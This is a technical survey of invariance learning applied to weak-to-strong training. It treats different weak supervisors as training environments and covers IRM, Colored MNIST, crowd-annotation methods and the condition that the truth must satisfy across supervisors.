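# Treating different weak supervisors as training environments for invariance learning

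## Background: weak supervisors, environments and invariant risk minimization

Invariance learning is a family of machine learning methods that train one model on several datasets, called environments, and keep only the patterns that predict the label in the same way in all of them. The environments usually differ in where the inputs come from, such as photographs from two countries or reviews from two websites. They can also differ in who supplied the labels, as when several fallible labellers, such as people, small models or hand-written rules, supervise the training of a more capable model. These labellers are the *weak supervisors*, and the more capable model is the *student*. The *truth* is the correct label, which the student should learn but is not given during training.

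Treating weak supervisors as training environments combines two lines of research that developed separately, one on training strong models with weak labels and one on removing misleading patterns from what a model learns.

### Weak-to-strong training

People who supervise a model more capable than themselves will sometimes misjudge its work. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by training a larger model on labels from a small model, which stood in for the human supervisors.

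One of their cases used images, with AlexNet as the supervisor. AlexNet is a neural network from 2012 that classifies 56.6% of photographs correctly on ImageNet, a standard test collection. The student was a newer network from the DINO family, which had learned image features without labels. The team had AlexNet label 40,000 photographs, trained a simple classifier on DINO's features to reproduce those labels, and tested it on 10,000 other photographs. The student classified 64.2% correctly, well above its supervisor. When trained on correct labels instead, it reached 74.9%.

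Burns and colleagues scored such results by the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. In the AlexNet case, the student recovered 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of about 0.42.

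In the main experiments, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language tasks when it learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. An extra loss term that rewarded the student for confident answers, even ones that contradicted the supervisor, raised this to nearly 80%. Students usually recovered only about 10% on reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies a person will prefer. Of all the tasks, this is the closest to how developers train assistants on human judgements.

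It is surprising that a student can beat its supervisor, since it is trained on the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations: the student has more capacity than the supervisor, it has stronger regularization (pressure towards simple solutions), or its training stops before it has absorbed the errors. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) argue that the student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

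A student may well copy its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues reasoned that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should reproduce its supervisor and recover none of the gap. They saw signs of this even with limited data. Students often agreed with their supervisors more frequently than the supervisors were right, which can only happen if the students repeat some of the mistakes. How much they copied depended on how easy the mistakes were to learn. When the researchers made labels wrong at random, the student was substantially more accurate than the labels. When they added to every question a sentence that gave away the supervisor's answer, the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

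EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the basic experiment with open models and found a PGR above zero on 21 language datasets. It described the same danger, which is that a student can lower its training loss by modelling the supervisor's errors along with the task. A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0. In the 2023 experiments, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, but Burns and colleagues cautioned that this may not last, because future models will be trained on large amounts of human text and will probably be good at predicting what people get wrong.

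Scores have risen since then, though not in every setting. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them spent a week tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training infrastructure, one of the agents' methods gained half a point, which was within the noise.

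In all these experiments, the student learns from one supervisor at a time. The labels then reflect both the truth and the supervisor's systematic errors, and the labels alone are not enough to distinguish the two. Adding a second supervisor with different systematic errors might help to separate them, provided that training keeps track of which supervisor gave each label.

### Environments and invariant predictors

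Invariance methods need a record of which environment each training example came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates this with a classifier for pictures of cows and camels. Most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts, so a network can do well in training by sorting green landscapes from beige ones, but it then fails on a cow on a sandy beach. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and 80% of the cows in the first and 90% in the second are on grass. The link between cows and grass varies in strength between the countries, while the link between cows and their shape does not. An algorithm that has each picture's country can detect this variation and ignore the background. Shuffling the pictures together without keeping their country removes the information it needs. Such shuffling is common. For example, the makers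 of MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits, mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would be similar, and so discarded any record of what was stable from one writer to the next.

Formally, an environment $e$ supplies pairs of an input $X^e$ and a label $Y^e$. The *risk* of a predictor $f$ in that environment is its average loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right]$$

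The loss $\ell$ measures how far a prediction is from the label. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM) or *pooled training*, combines the examples from all environments and minimizes their average loss. It exploits any pattern that lowers this average, whether or not the pattern is stable across environments.

The alternative splits the predictor into two steps. A *representation* $\Phi$ computes features from the input, and a final step $w$ turns the features into a prediction, which makes the whole predictor $w \circ \Phi$. Definition 3 in the paper by Arjovsky and colleagues then runs as follows. The representation elicits an *invariant predictor* if one and the same $w$ is the best possible final step in every environment:

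$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every } e$$

For the usual losses, squared error and cross-entropy, the best final step is the average label given the features. The definition therefore has an equivalent form that is easier to check:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

This must hold for every pair of environments $e$ and $e'$, and for every feature value $h$ that occurs in both.

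The same paper gives a small example that can be worked out by hand. The feature $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the label $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and a second feature $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. So $X_1$ is a cause of the label and $X_2$ is an effect of it. Let $\sigma^2$ be 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. In both environments, the best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $X_1$ itself. The best prediction from both features gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. Because the weights differ, the pair of features does not meet the definition, even though it predicts far better in training, with a mean squared error of about 0.9 in the first environment against 10 for $X_1$ alone. In a new environment where something sets $X_2$ to a million, the two-feature predictor makes enormous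 errors, while the prediction from $X_1$ is as good as before.

Invariance alone does not make a representation useful. A representation that maps every input to the same value satisfies the definition of invariance whenever the labels have the same average in every environment, but it contains no information that helps predict them.

### The IRM problem and the IRMv1 penalty

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) combines the two requirements:

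$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{for every } e$$

The sum favours accurate predictors, as in pooled training. The constraint admits only invariant ones, so the solution is the most accurate predictor among those that are invariant. The problem is hard to solve as it stands, because each constraint contains an optimization of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a version with a penalty, IRMv1:

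$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\, G_e(\Phi)^2 \right), \qquad G_e(\Phi) = \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w\Phi) \Big|_{w=1}$$

In this version $\Phi$ outputs the prediction directly, and the final step only multiplies it by a number $w$ fixed at 1. The first term is the risk, as before. The gradient $G_e$ in the second term measures how quickly the risk in environment $e$ changes when all the predictions are scaled slightly up or down. If the gradient is zero, no rescaling would improve the predictions in that environment. If the predictions are too large in magnitude in one environment and too small in another, the gradients are not zero and the penalty is positive. With squared error the gradient equals $2(\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)^2] - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)Y^e])$, so the penalty can be computed from two averages per environment.

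When $\lambda$ is zero, IRMv1 minimizes only the risks, and larger values increase invariance but reduce training accuracy. IRMv1 is also a weaker test than Definition 3 because it considers only rescalings of the prediction, not every possible final step. Even true invariance in the training environments carries over to new ones only under certain conditions. One condition is that the average label given its causes is the same in every environment.

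### Colored MNIST

The standard demonstration of IRM is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from the handwritten digits in three steps.

1. Each image gets a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. A random 25% of these labels flip, in every environment. The result is the final label.
3. Each image gets a colour, red for label 1 and green for label 0, except that the colour flips with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

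In training, colour agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the environment, and the digit agrees only 75% of the time. A learner that minimizes the pooled loss will therefore rely on colour, which agrees with the label only 10% of the time at test. Colour does not satisfy Definition 3, because a red image has label 1 with probability 0.8 in one training environment and 0.9 in the other. The digit does satisfy it. The rate of label noise is the same in both environments, so an image of a seven has label 1 with probability 0.75 in each.

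| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Model that cannot see colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal invariant predictor (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

Pooled training scored far below chance at test. IRM's training accuracy was about 17 points lower than that of pooled training, but its test accuracy came within about six points of that of a model trained on images without colour. Several later methods have narrowed that gap, and *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) gives test accuracies between 69.8% and 72.3% for three of them. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic because, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes, experimenters conventionally choose the settings for Colored MNIST using data from the test environment, which a developer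 facing an unknown environment would not have.

The record outside such constructed cases is mixed. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, cite large benchmark studies in which IRM had no consistent advantage over pooled training. In their own tests, they used three different mechanisms to produce a misleading cue in each of three text datasets. The cue varied in strength between two training environments and pointed to the wrong label in the test data. IRM beat pooled training on the test data in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on data that resembled the training data. In the earlier language studies they review, IRM also helped when researchers had built the environments to differ in the misleading cue, but did little when the environments were simply the genres of text already in a dataset.

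### Supervisors as environments

Arjovsky and colleagues thought that training on data pooled across environments had a good chance of success when humans provide the labels. In the dialogue that closes their paper, two students reason that annotators everywhere follow much the same process, so the relation between input and label is often stable. When each environment is a different weak supervisor, the labeling process changes from one environment to the next.

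The nearest precedent for treating labellers as environments comes from research on emotion. In *The Invariant Ground Truth of Affect*, Makantasis, Pinitas and colleagues (2022) had 50 people play three video games and rate their own arousal from the recordings. They treated each player as an environment, kept the features of the footage that correlated with the ratings in the same direction for enough players, and left out players whose pattern of correlations was unusual. Leaving those players out improved the models by more than 14% on one game and more than 6.5% on the other two. But each player rated only their own footage, so the inputs changed along with the labeller.

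The proposal for weak-to-strong training is to treat each supervisor as an environment, consisting of the inputs that supervisor labelled, and to train the student on all the environments with an invariance penalty. The hope is that mistakes differ between supervisors while the truth does not, so the student learns the truth.

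## Setting up the environments: which supervisor labels which inputs

A developer with several weak supervisors has to decide which of them labels which inputs. There are three basic designs:

- *Shared inputs*: every supervisor labels every input.
- *Random assignment*: each input goes to one supervisor, chosen by lot.
- *Separate fields*: each supervisor labels only inputs from its own field. For example, a doctor labels answers to medical questions and a lawyer labels answers to legal ones.

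The choice of which supervisor labels which inputs determines what differs between the environments. If the supervisors label the same inputs, or inputs are assigned to them at random, only the labelling differs. In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) use the term supervision drift for cases where the same input has different label probabilities in different contexts. They distinguish this from a change in the inputs, and note that most earlier work on weak supervision assumes a fixed relation between inputs and labels. If each supervisor labels a separate field, the inputs and the labelling change together.

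### The condition when all supervisors see the same kind of inputs

An invariant predictor requires the average label, given the student's features, to be the same in every environment. This condition becomes simpler when all supervisors label the same inputs or when inputs are assigned to supervisors at random.

Under shared inputs, the environments contain exactly the same inputs. Under random assignment they contain different ones, but the draw does not depend on what an input says, so each environment is a random sample from the same distribution. The features $\Phi(X)$ therefore also have the same distribution in every environment, and any feature value that occurs in one occurs in all. The environment label on $X$ can go, which leaves

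$$\mathbb{E}[Y_e \mid \Phi(X) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y_{e'} \mid \Phi(X) = h] \quad \text{for every } h$$

Subtracting one side from the other gives the *mean-zero disagreement condition*:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_e - Y_{e'} \mid \Phi(X)] = 0$$

The student treats inputs with the same features alike. Within each group of these inputs, any two supervisors must give the same label on average, but they may disagree about individual inputs as long as the disagreements cancel out.

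Under random assignment, no input has labels from two supervisors, so we cannot compute $Y_e - Y_{e'}$ for any single input. The condition is still well defined because the labelling functions $y_e(x)$ and $y_{e'}(x)$ exist for every input, including those the supervisor did not label. We can write it as $\mathbb{E}[y_e(X) - y_{e'}(X) \mid \Phi(X)] = 0$.

A small example shows how the condition works. Supervisors A and B mark answers as correct (+1) or incorrect (-1). Both are right 80% of the time, but A favours long answers. The four kinds of answer are equally common, and the supervisors give them these average labels:

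| Answer | A | B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Correct, short | 0.4 | 0.6 | -0.2 |
| Incorrect, long | -0.4 | -0.6 | 0.2 |
| Incorrect, short | -0.8 | -0.6 | -0.2 |

A student that distinguishes all four kinds violates the condition, because A and B disagree on average in every row. A student that distinguishes answers only by length also violates it, because the disagreement is 0.2 among long answers and -0.2 among short ones. A student that distinguishes answers only by correctness satisfies it, because the disagreements cancel among the correct answers and among the incorrect ones.

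The condition depends only on differences between supervisors. If B favoured long answers as strongly as A, every entry in the last column would be zero, and a student that copied the preference would satisfy the condition. Li and Cai show that this limit is general by writing each supervisor's labels as the truth plus an error. Adding any function to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the labels unchanged, so we can learn from disagreements how the errors differ, but not what they have in common.

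The environments also have to differ. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that two random subsets of one dataset are not diverse environments, because both follow the same distribution. Assigning inputs to supervisors at random produces such subsets, so all of the diversity has to come from the supervisors, and two copies of the same model would add none.

Supervisors can also differ too much for any representation to meet the condition exactly, even one that maps every input to the same value. Averaging the condition over all the groups gives $\mathbb{E}[Y_e] = \mathbb{E}[Y_{e'}]$, which is false if one supervisor gives the label +1 more often overall than another.

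### Shared inputs or random assignment on a fixed budget

The condition is the same for both designs, but they use labels differently. With two supervisors and 10,000 labels in total, having both supervisors label every input covers 5,000 inputs, while randomly assigning each input to one supervisor covers 10,000. Random assignment lets the student train on more inputs, but it makes the estimate of the supervisors' disagreement noisier.

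Suppose each supervisor contributes $m$ labels within one group. Let $V_e$ and $V_{e'}$ be the variances of their labels and $C$ the covariance between their labels on the same input. The variance of the estimated average disagreement is then

$$\frac{V_e + V_{e'} - 2C}{m} \ \text{(shared inputs)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{V_e + V_{e'}}{m} \ \text{(random assignment)}$$

If the labels in the group are evenly split between +1 and -1 and the supervisors agree on 80% of the inputs, the variance is $0.8/m$ with shared inputs and $2/m$ with random assignment. Random assignment therefore needs 2.5 times as many labels to measure the disagreement equally well. The variance is lower with shared inputs because part of the variation between inputs cancels out.

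Developers who collect several labels per input often merge them by majority vote. *To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compares this with training on the separate labels. Its analysis favours separate labels when error rates are high or when there are few labellers, but assumes that every label comes from the same noise process, regardless of who gave it. Invariance training requires a record of who gave which label, because each labeller is a separate environment and a majority vote would merge them all into one.

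### Matching features and guessing the labeller

Many methods for training across environments come from *domain adaptation*, which prepares a model for data unlike its training data. A common approach is to learn features that have the same distribution in every environment. Often a second network, the *discriminator*, is trained to predict the environment from the features, while the main network is trained to produce features that make this prediction harder.

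If all supervisors label the same inputs, or inputs are assigned to supervisors at random, the student learns what it would have learned from pooled training. Every representation already has the same feature distribution in every environment, so the discriminator can do no better than chance and its feedback is only sampling noise. In the example above, this is true whether the student keeps length among its features or ignores it.

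A variant compares the features separately for each label value, and this one does have an effect. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\Phi = h \mid Y_e = 1) = \frac{P(Y_e = 1 \mid \Phi = h)\, P(\Phi = h)}{P(Y_e = 1)}$$

$P(\Phi = h)$ is the same for all supervisors. If they also give the label +1 equally often, then the left-hand side matches across supervisors exactly when $P(Y_e = 1 \mid \Phi = h)$ does, which is the mean-zero disagreement condition. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that label-by-label matching could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does, because the mix of digits and the label rates are the same in all its environments. They also show that such matching generally fails when the input distribution changes.

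A discriminator can also become useful if its input includes the labels. In *Adversarial Learning for Chinese NER from Crowd Annotations*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built one to reduce the influence of individual annotators in named entity recognition (NER), the task of marking the names of people, songs or products in a text. They reasoned that a sentence alone is not enough to identify its annotator, so they also gave the discriminator the annotator's labels.

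Although this work came out a year before IRM, its discriminator tests nearly the same property. If sentences go to annotators at random, the probability that annotator $e$ produced a given set of labels is

$$P(e \mid \Phi, Y) = P(e)\, \frac{P(Y \mid \Phi, e)}{P(Y \mid \Phi)}$$

The features and labels together carry no information about the annotator exactly when the fraction equals 1, meaning that the labels do not depend on the annotator once the features are known. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) states that IRM reduces to this kind of conditional independence when the loss is cross-entropy and the final step can be any function. For labels of +1 and -1, this independence is again the mean-zero disagreement condition, because a label's average determines its whole distribution.

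Yang and colleagues' system applies this pressure to only part of the model. Two networks process each sentence, a common one and a private one, and the final tagger uses the features of both. The discriminator receives only the common features and the labels. Training therefore removes annotator-specific information from the common features, but the private network can still learn the annotators' habits. The system uses annotator identity only during training, as the discriminator's prediction target, so the tagger doesn't need it at test time.

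For the main dataset, 43 undergraduates labelled sentences from a chatbot application after fifteen minutes of instruction, with three annotators per sentence. Five undergraduates labelled two smaller sets from online shopping, with two annotators per sentence. Two experts labelled the sentences used to test the taggers. The scores are F1, which combines the share of marked names that are right with the share of true names that the tagger finds.

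| Data | Pooled training | With discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot sentences | 84.91 | 85.99 |
| Product titles | 73.91 | 75.15 |
| Shopping queries | 69.15 | 71.53 |

The system with the discriminator beat pooled training by 1.1 to 2.4 points. It also had a second sentence network that the pooled model lacked, so some of the gain may come from its larger size. A model trained on majority votes scored 81.57 on the chatbot sentences, worse than one trained on the pooled separate labels.

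### Keeping the annotators apart

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Learning as Domain Adaptation*, also treated each annotator as a domain, but did not try to remove the differences between annotators. They defined a domain as a distribution of inputs together with one annotator's labelling function, and noted that the inputs hardly differ between annotators. They treated each annotator's labels as correct for that annotator, and the expert, whose labels the model should predict at test time, as another domain.

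Their model adds small trainable modules, called adapters, to the language model BERT, whose own weights stay fixed. Each annotator has an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Multiplying this embedding by a learned matrix gives the adapter weights, so the same sentence gets different features for different annotators. When no expert labels are available, the method represents the expert by the average of all the annotators' embeddings. Because the adapter weights are linear in the embedding, this is the same as averaging the annotators' adapter weights.

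The team tested the model on English news, with 5,985 sentences and 47 annotators. Each annotator labelled 359 sentences on average, so a typical sentence had two or three sets of labels. Without expert labels, the model reached an F1 of 77.95, against 74.36 for pooled training, 75.28 for majority voting and 76.79 for the better of two methods that model each annotator's bias. Adding expert labels for 1% of the sentences (about 60) raised the score to 80.97. A model trained on those expert labels alone scored 72.35. With expert labels for every sentence, adding the crowd's labels raised the score only slightly, from 89.52 to 90.06.

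Another test is directly relevant to whether supervisors can serve as environments. Zhang and colleagues trained models on 85% of the crowd's labels to predict the rest. The model given each annotator's identity scored 77.12, and the one without it scored 68.15. The annotators evidently had stable habits that a model could learn, so it makes sense to speak of each one's labelling function.

This method keeps annotator identity as an input and averages the annotators' habits at the end without removing them, so any errors they share remain. In a two-dimensional plot, the average embedding lay close to the one learned from all the expert labels, yet 60 expert-labelled sentences were enough to improve the score by three points.

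Later methods also tend to model each annotator rather than look for what is invariant across annotators. According to *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026), perhaps the most common approach is forward correction. The model predicts the true label, a noise model for the annotator converts this into a prediction of the annotator's label, and the loss compares that prediction with the label the annotator gave. In its simplest form, the noise model is a table of how often the annotator confuses one class with another. Such a table cannot represent an annotator's preference for long answers, because it depends only on the true class.

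Other recent systems differ mainly in how they represent the annotators:

- Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators*, address tasks with few labels. They learn a feature space from related tasks and estimate the annotators' abilities within it.
- *QuMAB* (2025) predicts each annotator's label separately and takes a majority vote over the predictions when a single answer is needed.
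- *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025), on recognizing emotion in speech, extends systems that have a separate output layer for each annotator.
- *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trains a separate adapter for each annotator. A single shared model that received the annotator's ID was much worse at telling annotators apart, but separate adapters take more storage with every annotator added.

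### Separate fields

When each supervisor labels its own field, the invariance condition applies only to feature values that occur in more than one environment, and there may be no such values.

Suppose a doctor labels answers to medical questions and favours cautious wording, while a lawyer labels answers to legal questions and favours length. The student can easily tell from the words which field an answer belongs to. If its representation keeps the field, no feature value occurs in both environments, so there is nothing to compare. The following predictor then counts as invariant:

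$$w(\Phi(x)) = \begin{cases} y_{\text{doctor}}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is medical} \\ y_{\text{lawyer}}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is legal} \end{cases}$$

This single final step is the best possible one in both environments, as the definition requires, and no student could reach a lower risk on these labels. IRM selects the most accurate invariant predictor, which here is the one that favors caution in medicine and length in law.

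The IRMv1 penalty does not help either. With squared error, its gradient is zero in any environment where the prediction for every input equals the supervisor's average label for that input. *Enforcing Predictive Invariance across Structured Biomedical Domains* (2020) proves more generally that the best pooled predictor on a representation satisfies the IRM constraint if the representation retains everything that the input and the environment reveal about the label. The paper proposes a stricter requirement, RGM, that a predictor fitted without one environment must also do well in that environment. In the example, a final step fitted only to the lawyer's labels would have to predict the doctor's.

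Arjovsky and colleagues discuss two other responses to environments whose inputs do not overlap. One is to assume that the final step is simple, for instance linear, so that what it learns in one field extends to the other. The other is to transform the inputs into features that overlap, which here means discarding information about the field. Matching feature distributions across fields would encourage the student to do this, but it can also discard information about whether an answer is correct. If 80% of the medical answers and 50% of the legal ones are correct, a feature that records correctness has different distributions in the two fields, so matching would remove or distort it.

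Even a student that ignores the field faces a harder comparison than under random assignment. Write $\mathbb{E}_{\text{med}}$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{leg}}$ for averages over medical and legal answers. For answers with the same features $h$, the gap between the two supervisors' average labels splits into two parts:

$$\begin{aligned} \mathbb{E}_{\text{med}}[y_{\text{doctor}} \mid h] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{leg}}[y_{\text{lawyer}} \mid h] = {} & \mathbb{E}_{\text{med}}[y_{\text{doctor}} - y_{\text{lawyer}} \mid h] \\ & + \left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{med}}[y_{\text{lawyer}} \mid h] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{leg}}[y_{\text{lawyer}} \mid h]\right) \end{aligned}$$

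The first part is a real disagreement between the supervisors about medical answers. The second is the difference between the fields as the lawyer would judge them; for example, caution may be worth more in medicine. Since the lawyer never labels medical answers, the data show only the sum of the two parts.

A change in inputs alone can greatly weaken the match between a model's predictions and the labels. Shoeibi and colleagues kept one fixed set of labels for a gene-activity task and changed only the inputs, using measurements from different cell lines and days. A linear model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the labels when training and test conditions matched, and 0.40 when the cell line changed. When the model was trained on day 2 and tested on day 7, the correlation was 0.01. Someone who saw only the data from the two days could have mistaken this drop for a change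 of labeller.

*Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) also uses specialized supervisors in weak-to-strong training, but its aim is to find the right specialist for each example. The student first learns from a generalist. Specialists then label the examples, and for each example the method keeps the label closest to the student's current prediction. A filter removes doubtful labels from those kept, the student trains on the rest, and the process repeats with narrower specialists. On the image benchmark from Burns and colleagues, this beat training with a single supervisor by more than 15%. For invariance training, the discarded labels would be valuable because they show where specialists disagree about the same input.

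If labels from every specialist on every input cost too much, a developer can have each supervisor label a few inputs from the other's field. Suppose a share $q$ of the doctor's inputs are legal answers, and consider again the student that copies the doctor on medicine and the lawyer on law. Its IRMv1 gradient in the doctor's environment is now

$$G_{\text{doctor}} = 2q\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{leg}}\left[y_{\text{lawyer}}\,(y_{\text{lawyer}} - y_{\text{doctor}})\right]$$

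This is generally not zero, so the penalty can now detect the copying. But the penalty is the square of the gradient, so it grows with $q^2$, and a 10% share gives only a quarter of the penalty that a 20% share gives. A small exchange of inputs therefore needs a large penalty weight $\lambda$ to have much effect. The doctor will also probably be less accurate than the lawyer on legal questions, so some of their disagreement will come from the doctor's lack of knowledge rather than a preference for caution or length.

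## Checking whether the truth is what stays the same across supervisors

When the environments are supervisors, an invariance penalty can lead the student to the truth only if the truth predicts every supervisor's labels in the same way. The causal assumptions behind IRM don't establish this, because changing the supervisor violates them. The truth can still predict their labels in the same way, but only under a condition that many groups of supervisors will not meet. A developer can test for this condition with gold labels (labels known to be correct).

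### What IRM assumes about the label

Arjovsky and colleagues describe the data with a structural equation model. This is a list of equations, one per variable, each of which computes the variable from its direct causes (its *parents*) and some random noise. A new environment replaces one or more of the equations. Arbitrary changes to the label's own equation would make prediction impossible, so Definition 7 in their paper restricts them. The causes must not form a loop, the variance of the label given its parents must stay within a finite range, and the average label given its parents must not change:

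$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \text{Pa}(Y)] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{Pa}(Y)] \quad \text{for every } e$$

Environments may change the inputs freely and make the label more or less noisy. A predictor is invariant across all such environments exactly when it uses only the label's parents.

Replacing one supervisor with another breaks the rule about the average. The label's parents are now the features of an answer that the supervisors respond to, which are correctness and length for supervisors A and B from the previous section. A gives correct long answers an average label of 0.8, and B gives them 0.6. Being allowed to change the noise doesn't help when labels are +1 and -1, because the variance of such a label is 1 minus the square of its average, so a supervisor cannot become noisier without moving the average towards zero.

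The IRM paper's closing dialogue predicts that labels from people will be stable, provided that the annotation process is close to deterministic and "shared across environments". A small model or a written rule can be deterministic, but two different supervisors do not share an annotation process.

*Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "environments", which have different distributions of inputs, from "labelers", which have different ways of labelling, and notes that invariance methods typically assume stable labelling. It also proves that if two labellers see the same distribution of inputs, the total variation distance between their datasets equals their average disagreement. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A and B differ by 0.1 in their probability of marking an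 answer as correct, for all four kinds of answer, so the distance between their datasets is 0.1. This distance measures the size of the disagreement but not its direction, which also matters for invariance because disagreements in opposite directions can cancel out.

The direction of cause and effect also differs from IRM's examples, where the misleading feature is an effect of the label, so a student that keeps only the label's causes drops it. A supervisor sees an answer's length before labelling it. Length and correctness are both causes of the label, and a student that kept all the causes would keep both.

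### Methods for a label whose mechanism changes

Some researchers have dropped the assumption that the label's equation stays the same. Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, study linear models in which the environment can change both the weights and the noise in that equation. One of their examples has three input variables:

$$Y = a_e X_1 + X_2 + N_Y, \qquad X_3 = Y + X_1 + N_3$$

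Here $X_1$, $X_2$ and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The weight $a_e$ changes from one environment to the next. The best prediction of $Y$ from all three inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid X] = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_e - 1) X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} X_2 + \tfrac{1}{2} X_3$$

This is useless in a new environment without labels, where $a_e$ is unknown. But $X_3$ is an effect of the label, so its relation to the other inputs also contains $a_e$. The best prediction of $X_3$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$ is $(1 + a_e) X_1 + X_2$, which anyone can estimate without labels. Substituting it gives

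$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid X] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_e[X_3 \mid X_1, X_2] - X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} X_3$$

The weights in this formula are the same in every environment, and two training environments are enough to find them. Computing the remaining term for a new environment requires only that environment's inputs.

Du and Xiang assume that the label affects at least one input variable whenever the label's equation changes. Without such an effect, the inputs in a new environment carry no information about how the labels there depend on them, so the same inputs could go with two completely different sets of labels.

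Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, extend the idea to classification. With two classes, it comes down to a short calculation. Let $Z$ be an input feature that is an effect of the label, and let $g_+(x)$ and $g_-(x)$ be its averages for labels +1 and -1 when the other features equal $x$. The average of $Z$ given $x$ alone is a mixture of the two, and solving for the mixing weight gives

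$$P(Y_e = +1 \mid x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_e[Z \mid x] - g_-(x)}{g_+(x) - g_-(x)}$$

The method learns $g_+$ and $g_-$ from the training environments and $\mathbb{E}_e[Z \mid x]$ from the new environment's inputs. Both $g_+$ and $g_-$ must be the same in every environment. With $L$ classes, the method needs $L - 1$ such features, or an extra assumption about the form of the class probabilities.

No input feature can play this role for a supervisor's label, because the answer exists before anyone labels it. If a feature has no connection with the label once $x$ is known, $g_+$ and $g_-$ are equal and the formula divides by zero. If the feature is a cause of the label, as length is for A, then $g_+$ and $g_-$ differ between supervisors. Among the correct answers that A marks as correct, 56% are long, compared with 50% for B. A written comment by the supervisor would be an effect of the label,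 but supervisors probably differ in how they write comments too. Even where the method works, it predicts the labels of a new environment, which here would be the labels of another fallible supervisor rather than the truth.

### The condition the truth has to meet

Grunenwald and colleagues discuss the same violation in an appendix to their study of text classifiers. Some of their experiments include a hidden cause of the label, and they point out that changing its strength between environments breaks Definition 7. They state that IRM then fails because no stable relationship is left. This is too pessimistic for supervisors. Length affects A's labels but not B's, yet both give correct answers an average label of 0.6 and incorrect ones -0.6, so the relation between the truth and the label is the same for both.

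In general, the truth passes if a student whose only feature is the truth satisfies the mean-zero disagreement condition. Putting $\Phi(X) = T$ into that condition gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_e \mid T] = \mathbb{E}[Y_{e'} \mid T] \quad \text{for every pair of supervisors}$$

Numerical targets can meet this condition even when the supervisors differ greatly in quality. Suppose two valuers estimate house prices, and one is typically off by £10,000 and the other by £50,000. If both are right on average at every true price, then $\mathbb{E}[Y_e \mid T] = T$ for each of them, and the condition holds. It is not enough for each valuer's errors to average zero over all houses. A cautious valuer who puts cheap houses too high and expensive ones too low can have an average error of zero, but the condition fails if the other valuer is right on average at every price. Two valuers who were cautious to the same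 degree would meet it, since it requires only that they agree on average at each true price.

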